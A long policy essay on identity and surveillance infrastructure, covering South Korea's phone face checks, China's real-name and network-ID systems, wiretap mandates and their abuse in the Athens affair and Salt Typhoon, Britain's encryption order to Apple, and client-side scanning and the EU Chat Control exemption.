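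### Did the face checks reduce scams?

South Korea recorded 8,584 voice phishing cases from January to August 2026, 49 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to 안 (2026) in *이통3사, 이달부터 '더 저렴한 요금제' 알려준다⋯최적요금제 고지 의무화*. Losses fell by 56 percent to 387 billion won.

The face checks can explain very little of the fall in scams. They launched fully on 6 July, so the full launch covered less than two of the eight months. Before that, only about 1 percent of customers used the check, and it recognised 30 to 40 percent of faces in shops, 서 (2026) reported in *"현장 이용률 1%인데"…휴대폰 안면인증 의무화 앞두고 유통현장은 걱정*. On launch day, one Seoul shop told a reporter that one of its 31 customers had used it, according to 서 (2026) in *[안면인증 도입 첫날] 판매점 5곳 중 1곳...휴대전화 안면인증기 도입 저조*.

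The check could still help against thieves who open phone lines with stolen documents. Budget carriers, which sell mostly online, accounted for 92 percent of the counterfeit phones detected in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *Facial recognition becomes mandatory for new mobile accounts in South Korea* (2025). But an online face check is vulnerable to the injected deepfakes that are a problem for banks. It also does not help when someone opens a line in their own name and sells it to a scammer, because the face and the document are both genuine.

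Some of the government's other measures against daepo phones don't require collecting face data. Since 20 November 2026, new contracts have included a block on opening another line in the customer's name, unless the customer declines the block. From 3 December, phone companies must drop any shop where at least 0.05 percent of contracts over six months are fraudulent through intent or gross negligence. A company with too many such contracts can lose its licence or have to suspend business without prior warning. These penalties give sellers a reason to refuse suspicious customers, and they also affect dishonest shop staff, whom a face check might not stop.

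The phone companies' security is another concern. In July 2026 the regulator penalised KT, one of the three main carriers, for data breaches (PIPC, 2026). A company's promise not to store faces matters more if the company has trouble protecting the data it does store.

### Phone numbers and real names in China

China began requiring identification for new SIM cards in 2010. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, also requires platforms to refuse posting and messaging services to anyone who won't give their real identity. Platforms usually comply by verifying a phone number, since the carrier has already identified its owner. Most users can still display a nickname.

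That protection from other users now covers fewer accounts. In October 2023 the largest platforms said they would display the real names of popular accounts, starting with some that had more than a million followers and later some with more than 500,000. The platforms could do this quickly because they already had the names.

King-wa Fu, Chung-hong Chan and Michael Chau analysed 111 million posts from the first half of 2012 on Weibo, a Chinese social network that had recently introduced real-name registration. They concluded that the policy might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects. South Korean commenters risked lawsuits and fines, but Chinese users can go to prison for criticising the government, so identification is likely to deter much more legitimate speech in China.

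In December 2019 China started requiring phone shops to match a new customer's face with their identity document. Scammers could evidently still get phone lines by paying real people for them. In October 2020 police launched a national campaign against people who sold or rented out their SIM cards and bank accounts, and a 2022 anti-fraud law limited how many phone lines one person may hold.

Open Net says China later abandoned the face scans because they leaked data and failed to curb fraud, but it gives no evidence for this in its statement. National rules that took effect in June 2025 do bar organisations from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would work equally well.

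### A pseudonym the police can resolve

On 15 July 2025, formal rules also took effect in China for a national network identity service run under the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. To join, a person scans their identity document and face in the ministry's app and links a phone number. The service then issues a "network number", which is a string of letters and digits, and a digital certificate containing it. Neither shows the person's name or identity number in readable form.

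When the person signs up with a shopping site, they can choose to verify themselves through the app. The site asks the service whether the certificate is valid, and learns that a real, identified person is behind the account, but not their name. The service keeps the link between the network number and the legal identity, so the police can find out who the person is. Like the issuer in other central systems, the service can also learn where a person uses their identity. Preventing that would take a credential whose use the issuer can't trace.

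The government justifies the service on privacy grounds. Thousands of companies hold Chinese users' names and identity numbers, and any of them can leak or sell the data. Under the rules, a platform that accepts the network identity may not also demand a user's readable identity details, unless another law requires them or the user agrees. The service is formally voluntary. The argument that websites should hold fewer identity numbers is a good one, given the data breach at Nate and Cyworld.

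Critics worry more about the state than about shopping sites. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the 2024 draft to the health codes that controlled people's movements during the pandemic, and warned that it would make it possible to monitor everything a person does online. Her post disappeared from Weibo, which then suspended her account.

China's health codes are a worrying precedent because officials used a system meant to control a disease to stop a protest. In June 2022, after depositors had planned to protest about frozen savings, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which restricted their travel.

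The service reduces what companies can see about their users but adds to the state's surveillance capacity. Chinese police could already get users' names from platforms, so the service does not end anonymity that people previously had, but it removes the need to ask each company. A central record could show someone's accounts across many sites, and if platforms came to depend on the service, officials could lock a person out of all of them by cancelling one certificate.

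Few people had joined China's online ID service when the government issued the final rules in May 2025. Officials reported 16 million app downloads, 12.5 million completed checks and 6 million enrolled users, or about half a percent of the country's internet users. These figures come from the trial period, and use may have grown considerably since the rules took effect. People who avoid the service must still verify a phone number to post, so opting out only changes which organisation identifies them.

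## Wiretap mandates: access built for police and used by others

Chinese police can find out who is behind a network number because the designers of the identity service built in that access. Many democracies have long required phone companies to build in similar access to calls. Under these lawful interception rules, a network must be able to give the authorities access to communications when they have legal authorization. Legislators usually order this access openly, so its existence isn't function creep. But it now covers more services, and people without a warrant have exploited it.

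### How an exchange copies a call

Suppose detectives want to listen to a suspect's phone calls. They take a warrant to the phone company, where an authorised employee enters the suspect's number, the agency that should receive the calls and the warrant's expiry date into a management program. The program passes the number to the exchange, the computer that connects calls. The exchange checks each call against its list of targets. When it finds a match, it connects the call as usual but also sends the police a copy, with the phone numbers and times, without either caller noticing.

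The exchange cannot verify that a judge approved a tap. It copies the calls of any number on the list, so anyone who can alter the list can tap a phone. Preventing abuse depends on the employee who reads the warrant, the passwords that protect the program, and an audit record that intruders can't erase.

A central identity system could work in much the same way. Its server already receives a request each time a bank or hotel checks someone's identity. The operator could add a list of wanted people and alert the police whenever one of them opened an account or checked into a hotel. This would need little new equipment, so only rules and access controls would stop fraud checks from being used to track people.

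### CALEA, from telephones to broadband

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required US phone companies to be able to intercept communications on their networks. The FBI had complained that digital exchanges and services such as call forwarding were making lines harder to tap. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the networks, summarises the companies' duties in a November order, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). A carrier must be able to intercept a subscriber's communications, identify the numbers involved and deliver both to the government. It must do this unobtrusively and protect the privacy of communications that the government has no authority to intercept.

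Congress also limited the Act. Police can't dictate the design of a carrier's equipment. A carrier employee has to activate each tap, under a court order or other lawful authority, so police can't switch one on remotely. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and has the key. Congress also excluded "information services", which then included email and online bulletin boards. The Act originally dealt with the public telephone network, as the American Action Forum's *FCC May Be Overstepping on Cybersecurity* points out.

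As calls moved onto the internet, law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to extend CALEA. The law let the commission treat a company as a carrier if its service replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service and covering it was in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover broadband providers with their own lines and internet phone services that connect to ordinary phone numbers.

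The FCC had recently classified broadband as an information service under the main communications law, and CALEA excluded information services. The commission argued that CALEA defined carriers more broadly, so broadband could be an information service under the communications law and still be covered by CALEA. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2006 by two votes to one.

The 2005 extension resembles function creep in some ways, since an agency rather than Congress made it. But Congress had written the replacement clause, and an internet call is an obvious replacement for a phone call. Covering broadband is harder to justify because it carries much of what the 1994 exclusion seemed meant to protect. The order left email and messaging services themselves outside the Act. The FBI later sought a law to cover them, but Congress has not passed one.

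### Preserving a power while its reach grows

Supporters of CALEA said it would only "preserve" the ability to carry out authorised surveillance, and British ministers now defend their orders to Apple in similar terms. This is a reasonable argument. If a legislature has decided that judges may authorise wiretaps against kidnappers, a phone company shouldn't be able to undo that decision by buying an exchange that can't be tapped. Without a mandate, unelected engineers would in effect decide which crimes police can investigate.

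However, the same legal power can now yield much more information than it used to. A wiretap once required attaching equipment to a particular line, and the labour discouraged police from doing it often. Now that the function is built in, an employee can add a number in minutes. People also carry their phones everywhere, and a backup can hold years of photographs and messages that no company would have stored in 1994. CALEA did preserve the agencies' legal authority, as they say, but it also created a permanent wiretapping capability that hadn't existed in the same form, and that outsiders could try to take over.

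### What warrants and published counts control

According to the US courts' annual reports, judges authorised 1,154 criminal wiretaps in 1994, 4,148 in 2015 and 2,406 in 2022. By the end of 2015, that year's taps had contributed to more than 4,400 arrests, and about four-fifths of the applications concerned drugs. The reports can't show how many suspects police would have caught anyway, or how many taps depended on CALEA. Still, they suggest that wiretaps are useful and that built-in access has not led to mass tapping under ordinary criminal warrants.

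Judges refused no wiretap applications in 2015. This may be because judges approve requests too readily or because prosecutors drop weak ones before applying, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how strict the courts are. The total number of applications is more informative, because Congress and the press would notice a sudden rise.

The count leaves out national security surveillance, which a separate court supervises, and most requests for call records and stored email. It also leaves out unauthorised taps. Like the American rules on matching government records, a warrant restrains officials who intend to follow the law, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can change the target list.

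### The Athens affair

From about August 2004, when Athens hosted the Olympics, until March 2005, someone tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. *The Athens Affair* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), the main technical account, lists the prime minister among the targets, along with his defence and foreign ministers, top military and police officials, Greece's EU commissioner, activists and journalists.

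The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson supplied Vodafone's exchanges with basic elements of an interception function already installed. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords needed to activate it. Vodafone had not bought this package, so although its exchanges could copy calls, it lacked the management program that would have shown which calls they were copying.

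The intruders planted about 6,500 lines of code on the exchanges, according to The Register (2007). The code fed phone numbers to the dormant interception function and hid that it was running. The exchanges then sent copies of the targets' calls to a group of prepaid mobile phones.

Vodafone learned of the tapping by accident, when it asked Ericsson to find out why some text messages weren't getting through. Ericsson discovered the rogue software, which was eventually found on four exchanges. Vodafone's chief executive in Greece ordered it removed, which ended the tapping but also alerted whoever was responsible and kept investigators from watching the software in use. In July 2005 the company erased important log data and destroyed the visitor books at one exchange. Greek regulators fined it €76 million in December 2006.

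Nobody had identified the culprit when Blaze (2007) discussed the case in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the American embassy, but the missing records have made it hard to establish who was involved.

Opponents of wiretap mandates often cite the Athens case. One reply is that Vodafone had the interception function without its controls, so the case mostly shows the danger of a half-installed system. The built-in function saved the intruders much of the work, though people able to write software for a specialised telephone exchange might have found another way to listen. Ericsson presumably included the function because other customers needed it for their governments, so demand for lawful access in some countries created a risk in a country where the operator had never used the function.

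### What Salt Typhoon reached

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American internet providers. Investigators call the group Salt Typhoon. The FCC counts at least eight US communications companies among the victims. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) counts at least nine, including Verizon and AT&T. According to the FCC, the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

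According to TechTarget, the press soon reported that the hackers might also have entered the systems that carriers use to answer court-ordered requests. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, partly confirmed this in a joint statement. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

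Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that investigators found the breach had extended to interception systems, and that the hackers could target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. The official statement doesn't establish that the hackers used the wiretap function itself to listen to anyone, since they had broad access to the networks and may have had other means. Copies of wiretap requests would still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because they could show which of its agents the FBI was watching.

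The FBI has also had trouble protecting its own end of the system. On 17 February 2026 it began investigating unusual activity on an unclassified network that stored records of whom its targets were calling. According to Nextgov/FCW's sources, the intruders got in through a third party and probably saw targets' phone numbers, though the publication could not confirm reports of a link to China. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network also held personal information about the subjects of investigations.

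### A security duty that lasted ten months

In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against illegal interception by anyone. A company that didn't take basic measures, such as changing default passwords, would probably be breaking the law. *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), from EPIC, a privacy group that supported the ruling, describes it as a direct response to Salt Typhoon. The commission also proposed requiring a wide range of communications companies to write and follow plans for managing cyber risks.

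Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and it did so under a new chairman in November 2025, by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that the relevant section of CALEA covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", whereas the ruling applied to the carrier's whole network. It also held that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access to it and share more information about threats. The associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), arguing that the ruling had hindered their efforts to keep networks safe.

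In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) replied that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such vulnerabilities. The majority's reading of "switching premises" is plausible, since the phrase doesn't naturally describe a company's office computers. But if the ruling was defective because the FCC had skipped the formal process, the commission could have gone ahead with its proposed rules. It dropped those too. Carriers are still legally required to make their networks tappable and to control who activates a tap, but protection of the wider network, through which an intruder might reach the interception system, relies more on voluntary promises.

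Secrecy may have delayed better security too. Gallagher reports that a study CISA commissioned warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks, and that the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. Whether it would have prevented them is uncertain, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the study for early reconnaissance but did not get into American networks that way.

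Some possible routes for attackers stayed open after the hacks became public. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data centre space or network connections in the United States. One company's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

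### Britain's orders to Apple

The British government has tried to get access to stored backups as well as live communications. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, ordering it to maintain the ability to help investigators. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and investigators need separate authority to obtain a particular person's data.

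Apple encrypts iCloud backups by default but keeps the keys in its data centres, so it can decrypt them when the police have a warrant. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys for most data, including backups and photos, on the user's devices. Apple then can't read that data for the police, and someone who breaks into Apple's servers can't read it either.

The government reportedly gave Apple a notice in January 2025, which the Washington Post revealed on 7 February. Computer Weekly reported that the notice required Apple to extend existing police access to people who used the feature. A later court filing indicated that the notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

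Later that February, Apple withdrew the feature from Britain, saying that it had never built a back door and never would. New British users can no longer turn the feature on, and existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had not set a deadline, according to a MacRumors report of 19 November 2026 cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

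American politicians objected to an order that would have exposed their citizens' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Britain issued another notice in September, this time limited to "British users", according to the Financial Times. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* notes that the phrase could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country. Pressure from an ally seems to have narrowed the order but did not restore the feature to people in Britain.

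Apple challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim in October 2025 after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals have a separate claim. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the judges' ruling on secrecy (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

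Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate a company's privacy features, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than necessary. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government's reply that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help. That description is fair for accounts with standard encryption, but Apple has no such ability for accounts that already use Advanced Data Protection. For those accounts, Apple would have to obtain keys that the feature was designed to keep from it.

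### Keeping the order secret

The government at first wanted to keep the existence of Apple's case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to hide who the parties were or what the case was about (Singh and Johnson, 2025). Ministers still would not confirm that the notice existed. In February 2026 the information regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny that it held information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

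On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice existed. The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They inferred that the government had authorised briefings to newspapers about it, so hostile states and criminals would learn little from official confirmation. But they agreed that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security.

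This distinction between existence and content makes sense. Police have good reason to hide a wiretap from its target, and the details of a notice might help criminals avoid detection. But an order that leads to millions of people losing a security feature is different from a live operation, as Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer, argued in Martin's article. Secrecy also obstructed democratic scrutiny. The security minister declined in Parliament to answer a question about the notice. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

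The government may still avoid a public ruling on the notice itself. The tribunal noted in April 2025 that ministers can withdraw or settle a case if they don't want to depart from their policy of neither confirming nor denying.

### Refusing to build

Apple's response has protected its users outside Britain, who can still use Advanced Data Protection. It also seems to have avoided creating a new way into those accounts that hackers could find. No one can trick or order engineers into using a key the company doesn't have, so not having a key is a stronger barrier than a rule about when to use one.

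Apple's refusal has left Britons with weaker security. Martin suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, since new British accounts now use standard encryption and Apple can open them under a warrant. The government has therefore gained much of the access it wanted for future users, although Apple built nothing new. Officials might also try to get around encryption by having devices scan files before encrypting them.

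Other companies would find it harder to refuse. Apple could remove one optional feature and keep selling phones, but a phone company has to connect calls and a bank has to check its customers' identities. An identity provider would be in a stronger position if its system never recorded where people used their credentials. The police would have to get a court or minister to order the provider to change the system and start recording, and the new records wouldn't cover earlier use.

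## Content scanning: how a list of forbidden images can grow

End-to-end encryption prevents anyone who intercepts a message from reading it, but the sender's phone can still check the message before encrypting it. Supporters of this method, called client-side scanning, mainly want to use it to find images of child sexual abuse. Email, cloud storage and social media companies have searched for such images on their own servers since about 2009. A scanner needs either a list of forbidden images or a program that recognises them, and both can be extended to new targets. Companies, courts and lawmakers have already applied similar tools to terrorist videos, pirated films and private conversations. Most of the known growth so far has been public, although critics have worried most about a government changing a list in secret.

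### Hash matching and classifiers

Hash matching finds copies of pictures already identified as illegal. Analysts at an organisation such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirm that a picture shows abuse. Software then converts the picture to a string of numbers called a hash. Companies receive a list of these hashes instead of the pictures. When a user uploads a photo, the company computes its hash and checks it against the list. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known system, measures patterns of light and dark, so a resized copy gets nearly the same hash as the original. The company decides how close a match has to be. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

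A hash list can't recognise a new picture, so companies use classifiers for that, programs trained on examples to estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. Other classifiers look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash lists because they have no confirmed original to compare with. They have to infer a person's age and a photo's purpose from the photo itself, and a picture a parent takes for a doctor can resemble one an abuser takes.

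Hash lists are less adequate against generative AI because a newly generated image isn't on any list until an analyst finds it. The IWF identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Child-protection groups therefore have a good reason to ask for classifiers, although these are less accurate than hash lists.

### From a match to a name

A match identifies a file, which matters to the police only once someone links it to an account holder. US law requires companies to report to NCMEC any apparent abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. A report typically includes the user's internet address and an email address or phone number. NCMEC passes the report to police in the relevant country, who can ask the internet provider for the subscriber's name. Real-name rules like China's shorten this process because the phone number on the account is already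 linked to a legal identity.

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google closed his account and reported him, as Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times the following year. Police got a warrant for the contents of his account and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had trouble reaching him with the news because Google had also cut off his email and phone number. Google still refused to restore the account.

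US courts disagree about whether a match alone allows investigators to open a file without a warrant. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California held that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported after a hash match, because no Google employee had looked at them first. Other appeals courts have allowed such searches.

Some scanners only warn the user. Apple's Communication Safety feature checks photos on a child's phone for nudity, blurs any nude images and warns the child, without notifying Apple or the police. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, the software developer Tsai (2025) wondered whether this would satisfy a planned European law. A reader replied that the feature protects children from nude images, whereas the law aims to catch adults who share abuse material. A scanner that only warns the user creates much less surveillance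 capacity, but it doesn't help police find abusers.

### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a messaging service carries 10 billion messages and one in a million is illegal, so 10,000 are illegal. A classifier that detects 90 percent of them finds 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legal messages, it raises about 10 million false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each flag would need about 28,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on lawful private messages.

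The outcome depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. When Apple designed a hash-matching system in 2021, it assumed one false match per million photos. At that rate, the same service would raise about 10,000 false alarms, roughly one for each correct flag. When Apple tested the system on 100 million photos, it found only 3 false matches, a rate that would mean about 300 false alarms. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how common illegal messages are and real services can combine several signals before acting. But they show why checking everyone's messages against a list of known images is much easier to justify than running a classifier on them.

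### What scanning finds

NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, most of them from technology companies. The IWF considers matching known images effective and protective of privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. The European Commission says companies' reports have been critical to identifying abuse for more than fifteen years, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves to extend child abuse detection rules*.

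In December 2020, a change in EU privacy law led Facebook to stop scanning private messages in Europe. Over the next 18 weeks, NCMEC counted 58 percent fewer reports concerning the EU. There is no reason to think that abuse fell by nearly that much, so scanning had evidently been producing most of the reports.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of crimes. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the child exploitation content it reported in October and November 2020. Germany's federal police received about 205,700 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and judged only a little over half of them relevant under criminal law. Some of the rest concerned material that is legal in Germany, so not all of them were software errors. Every irrelevant report still gave the police information about someone whose conduct was apparently not criminal.

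Nobody has established how many children are rescued because of scanning. According to the anoni.net digest, a representative of the German civil society group Digitale Gesellschaft says the Commission's own assessment leaves unclear whether mass scanning is proportionate.

### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

Apple searched for abuse images much less than its competitors did. In 2020 it sent NCMEC 265 reports, while Facebook sent over 20 million. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos on American customers' iPhones as they uploaded them to iCloud.

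Each iPhone would carry an encrypted list of hashes. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its hash and compare it with the list, using cryptography that hid the result even from the phone. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a small copy of the picture. Every matching voucher would also contain one piece of a key. Apple could assemble the key only after an account passed a threshold of about 30 matches, and the key would open only the matching vouchers. An Apple employee would look at the small copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report its holder to NCMEC.

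Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, which is believable for accidental errors. At one false match per million photos, a person with 100,000 photos would average 0.1 false matches, so reaching 30 by chance is practically impossible. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and an attacker could create them deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's operating system and produced two unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that the programmers had used an early version of the software, and that a second hash test on its servers would catch such forgeries.

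The more serious objection was that nothing in the design restricted the list to child abuse images. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University, who had built a similar system, gave this warning in the Washington Post. Because the hashes were encrypted, a user could not tell whether one stood for an abuse image or a protest poster. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

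Apple answered that it would use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently. Every iPhone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it so that people could check. Apple also said that its reviewers would notice if matches showed something other than abuse, and that it would refuse any government's request to add other material.

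These safeguards would have made it hard for one government to alter the list secretly. They would have protected less against an open legal order, because to refuse one, Apple might have had to break the law or withdraw a product, as it later withdrew encrypted backups in Britain. Before 2021, Apple could tell governments that it had no tool for searching the photos on people's phones, and the plan would have ended that defence.

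Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it announced Advanced Data Protection, the encryption feature that Britain's orders later targeted. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple adopted its critics' argument, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". The decision also left victims without a system that could have found copies of their abuse images on iCloud. In December 2024 a woman whose abuser had photographed her as a child sued Apple for dropping it.

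### Lists and scanners that did expand

The clearest case of a child-protection list system serving a new purpose is Cleanfeed, a filter that BT, a large British internet provider, introduced in 2004 to block web addresses on the IWF's list. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. Mr Justice Arnold agreed, partly because BT would only have to use a technical solution that it "already employs for a different purpose". Because BT already had the filter, the new use would cost little, which made it easier for the court to consider the order proportionate. Courts have since ordered providers to block many other piracy sites.

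Hash matching spread to terrorist content in December 2016, when Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of such images and videos. It proved useful in March 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. But it is harder to agree on what counts as terrorist content than on what counts as child abuse, and the same footage can be propaganda or evidence. In 2017 YouTube introduced classifiers for extremist videos and removed thousands of recordings that activists had made to document the war in Syria.

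The terrorism list is separate from the child abuse lists, and a match more often leads to removal than to a police report. Hash matching has therefore spread further than its use to identify people. Other extensions give victims more control. Since 2021, adults who fear that someone will post their intimate pictures have been able to hash the pictures on their own phones and send only the hashes to participating platforms. In June 2025 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, proposed requiring some services to use hash matching to detect terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent.

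Scanning is now also used against fraud. Google's Pixel phones can analyse a call for signs of a scam and warn the user during the conversation. The feature is off by default, and Google says the audio stays on the phone. When Google previewed the feature, Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, warned that it prepared the way for centralised client-side scanning. This is still only a fear, because nobody but the user receives the warnings. If banks or police began to receive them, the feature would become a way to monitor calls.

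There is no public evidence that a government has secretly added political images to a list of child abuse images. That is only partly reassuring, because outsiders can't inspect the pictures behind the hashes.

### Europe's exemption and its end dates

The EU has tried to limit scanning with a sunset clause. In December 2020 its confidentiality rules for phone calls began to cover messaging and web-based email, so companies needed an exemption to keep scanning private messages. Lawmakers passed one in July 2021 that would expire in August 2024. It let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming while lawmakers negotiated a permanent law. They had not agreed on one by 2024, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do this scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*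 (Reuter, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption for another two years. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. They also wanted to narrow the scanning, but talks with the Council, which represents national governments, failed. On 26 March 2026 MEPs voted 311 to 228 against the extension, and the exemption expired, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Most MEPs had accepted some scanning two weeks earlier, so they were rejecting the terms on offer more than scanning itself.

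The exemption was back within four months. In July the Council returned the proposal to Parliament for a second reading, a stage at which a text passes unless an absolute majority of all MEPs votes to reject or amend it. That majority was 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). On 9 July, 314 MEPs voted to reject the text and 276 to keep it, so it passed. Over 100 MEPs were absent, which had the same effect as voting to keep it.

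Amendments to narrow the scanning failed in the same way, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes mass scanning. One that would have limited scanning to specific suspects received 322 votes. Others that would have excluded new images and grooming received 345 and 346 votes, the latter 14 short of passing.

MEPs did find enough votes to keep end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. Their amendment excludes any message where such encryption "is, has been or will be applied", a phrase meant to also rule out client-side scanning. France objected that this wording was very broad, but accepted it so that "alerts can resume", according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). Hungary voted against the text and Belgium abstained. The new exemption took effect on 31 July 2026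 and lasts until 3 April 2028.

### Did the sunset clause work?

Because the EU exemption had an end date, it lapsed when lawmakers failed to agree. Britain's wartime identity-card law, by contrast, continued until ministers chose to end the emergency. The need for a new law also gave MEPs the leverage to add the encryption exclusion.

But the exemption returned even though more MEPs voted to reject it than to keep it. Supporters can fairly reply that the absolute-majority rule applies to all second readings and that the absent members could have come to vote. Still, a sunset clause is meant to make those who want a power win approval for it again, and in July the procedure instead required opponents to win an absolute majority to block the exemption. A clause that required a majority of votes cast for every renewal would have prevented this.

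The next review may also come too late to help decide whether to extend the exemption. The exemption, as set out in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), requires governments to publish how many reports they receive, how many children they identify and how many perpetrators they convict, figures the debate has lacked. But the Commission has 18 months to write its evaluation, so it may arrive around the end of January 2028, about nine weeks before the exemption expires. The last extension was proposed 15 weeks before the deadline and was not adopted in time.

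The law also requires a person to confirm new images and suspected grooming before the company reports them. Companies can keep the data for no more than 12 months, and users can challenge a report or a blocked account. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse, without working out what a conversation is about. For grooming, one such pattern mentioned in the law is an age difference between the people talking. Companies need to know users' ages to detect this, which could give them another reason to run age checks.

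### The fight over a permanent law

The Commission's original proposal, from May 2022, would have let authorities order companies to scan, even in encrypted services. Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages in 2023, and the national governments dropped the idea in November 2025. The governments also dropped compulsory scanning but want to make voluntary scanning permanent.

*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that MEPs want searches limited to known material, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. They would accept compulsory orders on those terms. The Council worries that companies would find less abuse material if searches were targeted this way, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). They probably would, because hash matching often finds people nobody suspected. A law that let companies check everyone's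 unencrypted messages against known images only would keep much of this benefit with far fewer false alarms. But everyone would still be searched without suspicion, which many MEPs object to.

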